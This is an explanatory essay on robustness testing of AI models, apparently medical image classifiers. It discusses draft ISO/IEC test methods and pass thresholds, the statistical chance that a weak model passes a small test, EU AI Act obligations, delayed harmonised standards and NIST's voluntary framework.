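The draft recommends working from the top down at inception. A team building a driverless car would start with the places where the car will drive, divide the conditions there into weather, lighting and road surface, and derive perturbations from each. Later, the team can work from the bottom up, collecting failures from the field and looking for kinds of perturbation that nobody predicted. The photographs rejected in Thailand would have been useful for this.

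The requirement to test combinations matters because two mild problems can be serious together. A retinal model might lose 4 points of recall in dim light and 3 points from slight blur, but 15 points when a photograph is both dim and blurred. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten perturbations form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The draft leaves the tester to decide which combinations are meaningful.

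Separate thresholds for each part of the domain prevent a good average from hiding a weak region. They also let the supplier set an easier threshold wherever the model is weak. The draft requires suppliers to justify both the thresholds and how they divide the data, so a buyer should read those justifications as carefully as the scores.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

Where the draft lets a tester declare a model robust, it requires the tester to set the threshold beforehand, based on the task, the domain, the context of use and accepted good practice. Otherwise, a supplier could measure a 7-point drop and then set the acceptable limit at 8 points.

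| Method | When a model passes under the draft |
|---|---|
| Performance drop | The measured drop is below the threshold |
| Tests of a stated property | The failure rate is below the threshold |
| Probability of a violation | The estimated probability is below a critical value |
| Separability metrics, such as those that estimate the smallest harmful perturbation | No pass mark; use only to compare models |
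| Curvature analysis | No pass mark; use only to compare models |

Curvature analysis assumes that ordinary inputs, despite having thousands of values each, lie near a much simpler surface. A network maps that surface to a surface of outputs, and the less the output surface bends, the less a change in the input should affect the network. Bending has no natural unit that a hospital could compare with its needs, which is a good reason to use it only for ranking models. The draft puts Shannon entropy under the same heading as the probability of a violation, but entropy isn't a probability of failure, so it is unclear how a tester would apply the pass mark to it.

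The draft's test can be lenient even with a threshold set beforehand, because it compares the threshold with the measured drop in accuracy, which varies by chance. Suppose the threshold is 5 points, and dim light turns 8% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The model's true drop is 6 points, but its measured drop could fall below 5, and it would pass.

| Illustration: photographs in the test | Chance that the model passes |
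|---|---|
| 200 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 1% |

A supplier whose model ought to fail is therefore more likely to pass with a small test. If the supplier repeats the test on four fresh sets of 200 photographs, the chance of at least one pass rises to 74%. Part 1 is better on this point because it bases the decision on an appropriate statistical test. A buyer can guard against false passes by requiring the upper end of the 95% interval for the drop to be below the threshold, and by asking how many tests the supplier ran.

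### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name, which may be the developer or the system designer. Fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

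| Provision | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the tests, the test data and the metrics for robustness, explain why the performance metrics are appropriate, and include dated and signed test reports |
| Article 13(3)(b) | Tell deployers what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and which known or foreseeable circumstances may affect it |
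| Article 15(1) | Achieve an appropriate level of all three, consistently throughout the system's life |
| Article 15(3) | Declare the levels of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use |
| Article 15(4) | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Article 15(5) | Make it resilient to outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance |

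None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold for robustness. Article 15(2) instead directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

Article 15(4) allows a provider to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so the model itself can be fragile. It also requires the provider to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning. For example, a sepsis model that learned from diagnoses prompted by its own alerts might become more confident for no good reason. Article 15(5) requires providers to address attacks where appropriate, including adversarial examples and the manipulation of training data.

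Article 13 is the most useful provision for a clinic. It requires the provider to state in the instructions the level of robustness tested and the circumstances that could reduce it, which for a retinal model should include dim light. But the Act mentions metrics in the instructions only for accuracy, so a provider might argue that a general sentence about robustness is enough. A deployer could hardly learn from such a sentence what level to expect.

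For most of the listed uses, the Act requires only that the provider assess its own compliance, with no outside body involved. This is a weak check on resistance to attack, because outsiders have often broken defences that developers had tested themselves.

### New dates and an unfinished standard

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The later date would probably apply to a retinal model sold as a medical device.

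Providers are still waiting for a harmonised standard on robustness. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a "trustworthiness framework" for this purpose, and robustness is item 7 of the Commission's request, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21 prEN AI* explains.

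The requested standards are late. Tamponi and colleagues give their original deadline as 30 April 2025, which later slipped to early 2026. The plan has also changed. An entry in *AI trustworthiness framework*, a set of project pages from the German standards institute DIN, describes a joint part on accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025. DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5 (EN 18229-5), both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

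That leaves just under 16 months before the first duties apply. The part on logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after its due date. The part on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The robustness part may go faster if its writers can reuse text from the earlier joint project, but a provider would be unwise to count on having it by December 2027.

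A separate cybersecurity standard, EN 18282, covers attacks and reached the draft stage in June 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a given vulnerability, including adversarial examples. The ISO/IEC draft treats resistance to adversarial examples as one kind of robustness, so a provider that follows both will have to report some of the same tests twice.

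Europe has adopted Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series (CEN/CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Part 1 is a technical report that describes methods and sets no requirements, so following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to explain in its technical documentation how it met the law by other means. Under Article 43(1), providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, also lose the option of assessing themselves and must use an outside body if there is no harmonised standard or substitute from the Commission.

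### The voluntary American framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers robustness mostly under "measure". Organisations that follow it measure performance under conditions similar to deployment, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. They also evaluate security and resilience, monitor the system in use, and check that it can fail safely when it operates beyond its limits.

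Like the AI Act, the framework lets the organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable. It goes further than the Act's usual procedure by recommending regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system. An organisation can ignore that advice without penalty, but a provider that breaks the Act's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

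### Are general rules too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that rules written for every kind of AI leave providers to choose their own tests and thresholds. A provider can then formally comply by choosing an easy test, while a more conscientious one cannot know whether it has done enough. They also object that the ISO/IEC series covers only neural networks, leaving out simpler models such as decision trees, and that it treats all neural networks alike.

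Two studies of medical image classifiers show how much the right test can vary. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays, without any attacks. Both teams measured how well the classifier separated ill patients from healthy ones before and after the attacks or the switch to American images, but a good result in one study would not be evidence about the risk examined in the other.

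Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for principles and vocabulary, and adding more specific layers below them. Each sector would have its own standard and a list of relevant perturbations, organised by use, data and type of model. A shared repository would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose new ones without waiting years for a revised standard. The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where providers test systems under realistic conditions and an authority supervises.

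Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of requirements that apply to every sector, with additions only where strictly necessary, and expects these requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". They accept that fewer standards take less work to write and keep up to date, but doubt that one document can be both general and precise. They point out that the Commission's own request calls for specifications for particular uses where relevant, and at least for a range of technical options with guidance on choosing among them.

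Their example of the two classifiers also counts against their argument. Both classifiers detect disease in medical images, so the same healthcare standard would cover them and would still have to leave the choice of test open. To specify the test, the standards bodies would need rules for each use, and they are already struggling to finish one general set. The repository is more practical because it can grow one use at a time.

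Tamponi and colleagues wrote before they knew how specific Part 3 would be. The December 2025 draft answers some of their criticism by naming test methods and requiring providers to justify their thresholds. It still doesn't help a provider decide whether a drop of 3 points or 10 is acceptable for a retinal model. That depends on how much harm a missed case does, which people who know eye screening are best placed to judge. But much of the remaining vagueness has nothing to do with the sector. A general standard could require a minimum baseline performance, a margin of error for every drop and a record of failed tests. These rules would suit both a retinal model and a program that screens job applicants.

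### Who can use the documents?

| Document | Whom it serves best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives, thresholds and test records under the Part 3 draft | Developer | No duty to show them to a buyer |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | Authorities, and any security assessor who works for them | Buyers have no general right to see it |
| Agreement between a provider and its suppliers, under Article 25(4) of the Act | System designer | The parties negotiate the details |
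| Instructions for use under Article 13 | End user | No results from the user's own site |

Developers are best served, because they write most of these documents and can see all the results behind them. System designers depend on what they can negotiate. If a designer builds a high-risk system around someone else's model, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement that gives the designer the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The designer could use this agreement to obtain separate scores for each condition, or permission to run stress tests. The duty generally doesn't extend to suppliers of free and open-source components, so a designer who downloads a model found through a public ranking may have to do all the testing alone.

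A security assessor needs access to the system more than documents about it. Under Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, an authority can obtain the source code of a high-risk system, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient. An assessor hired by a hospital has no such right and must rely on the contract for access.

Reading the standards can cost money. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on human oversight alone, and Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright keeps such texts from the public. A small clinic is therefore unlikely to know what its supplier's claim of conformity covers.

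Of these documents, a nurse is likely to see only the instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers, such as the clinic, to follow them and, where they control the input data, to make sure that the data suit the system's purpose. This gives providers a reason to define the conditions of use narrowly. A provider could write "use only in good light", and a clinic without a suitable room would have to solve the problem itself.
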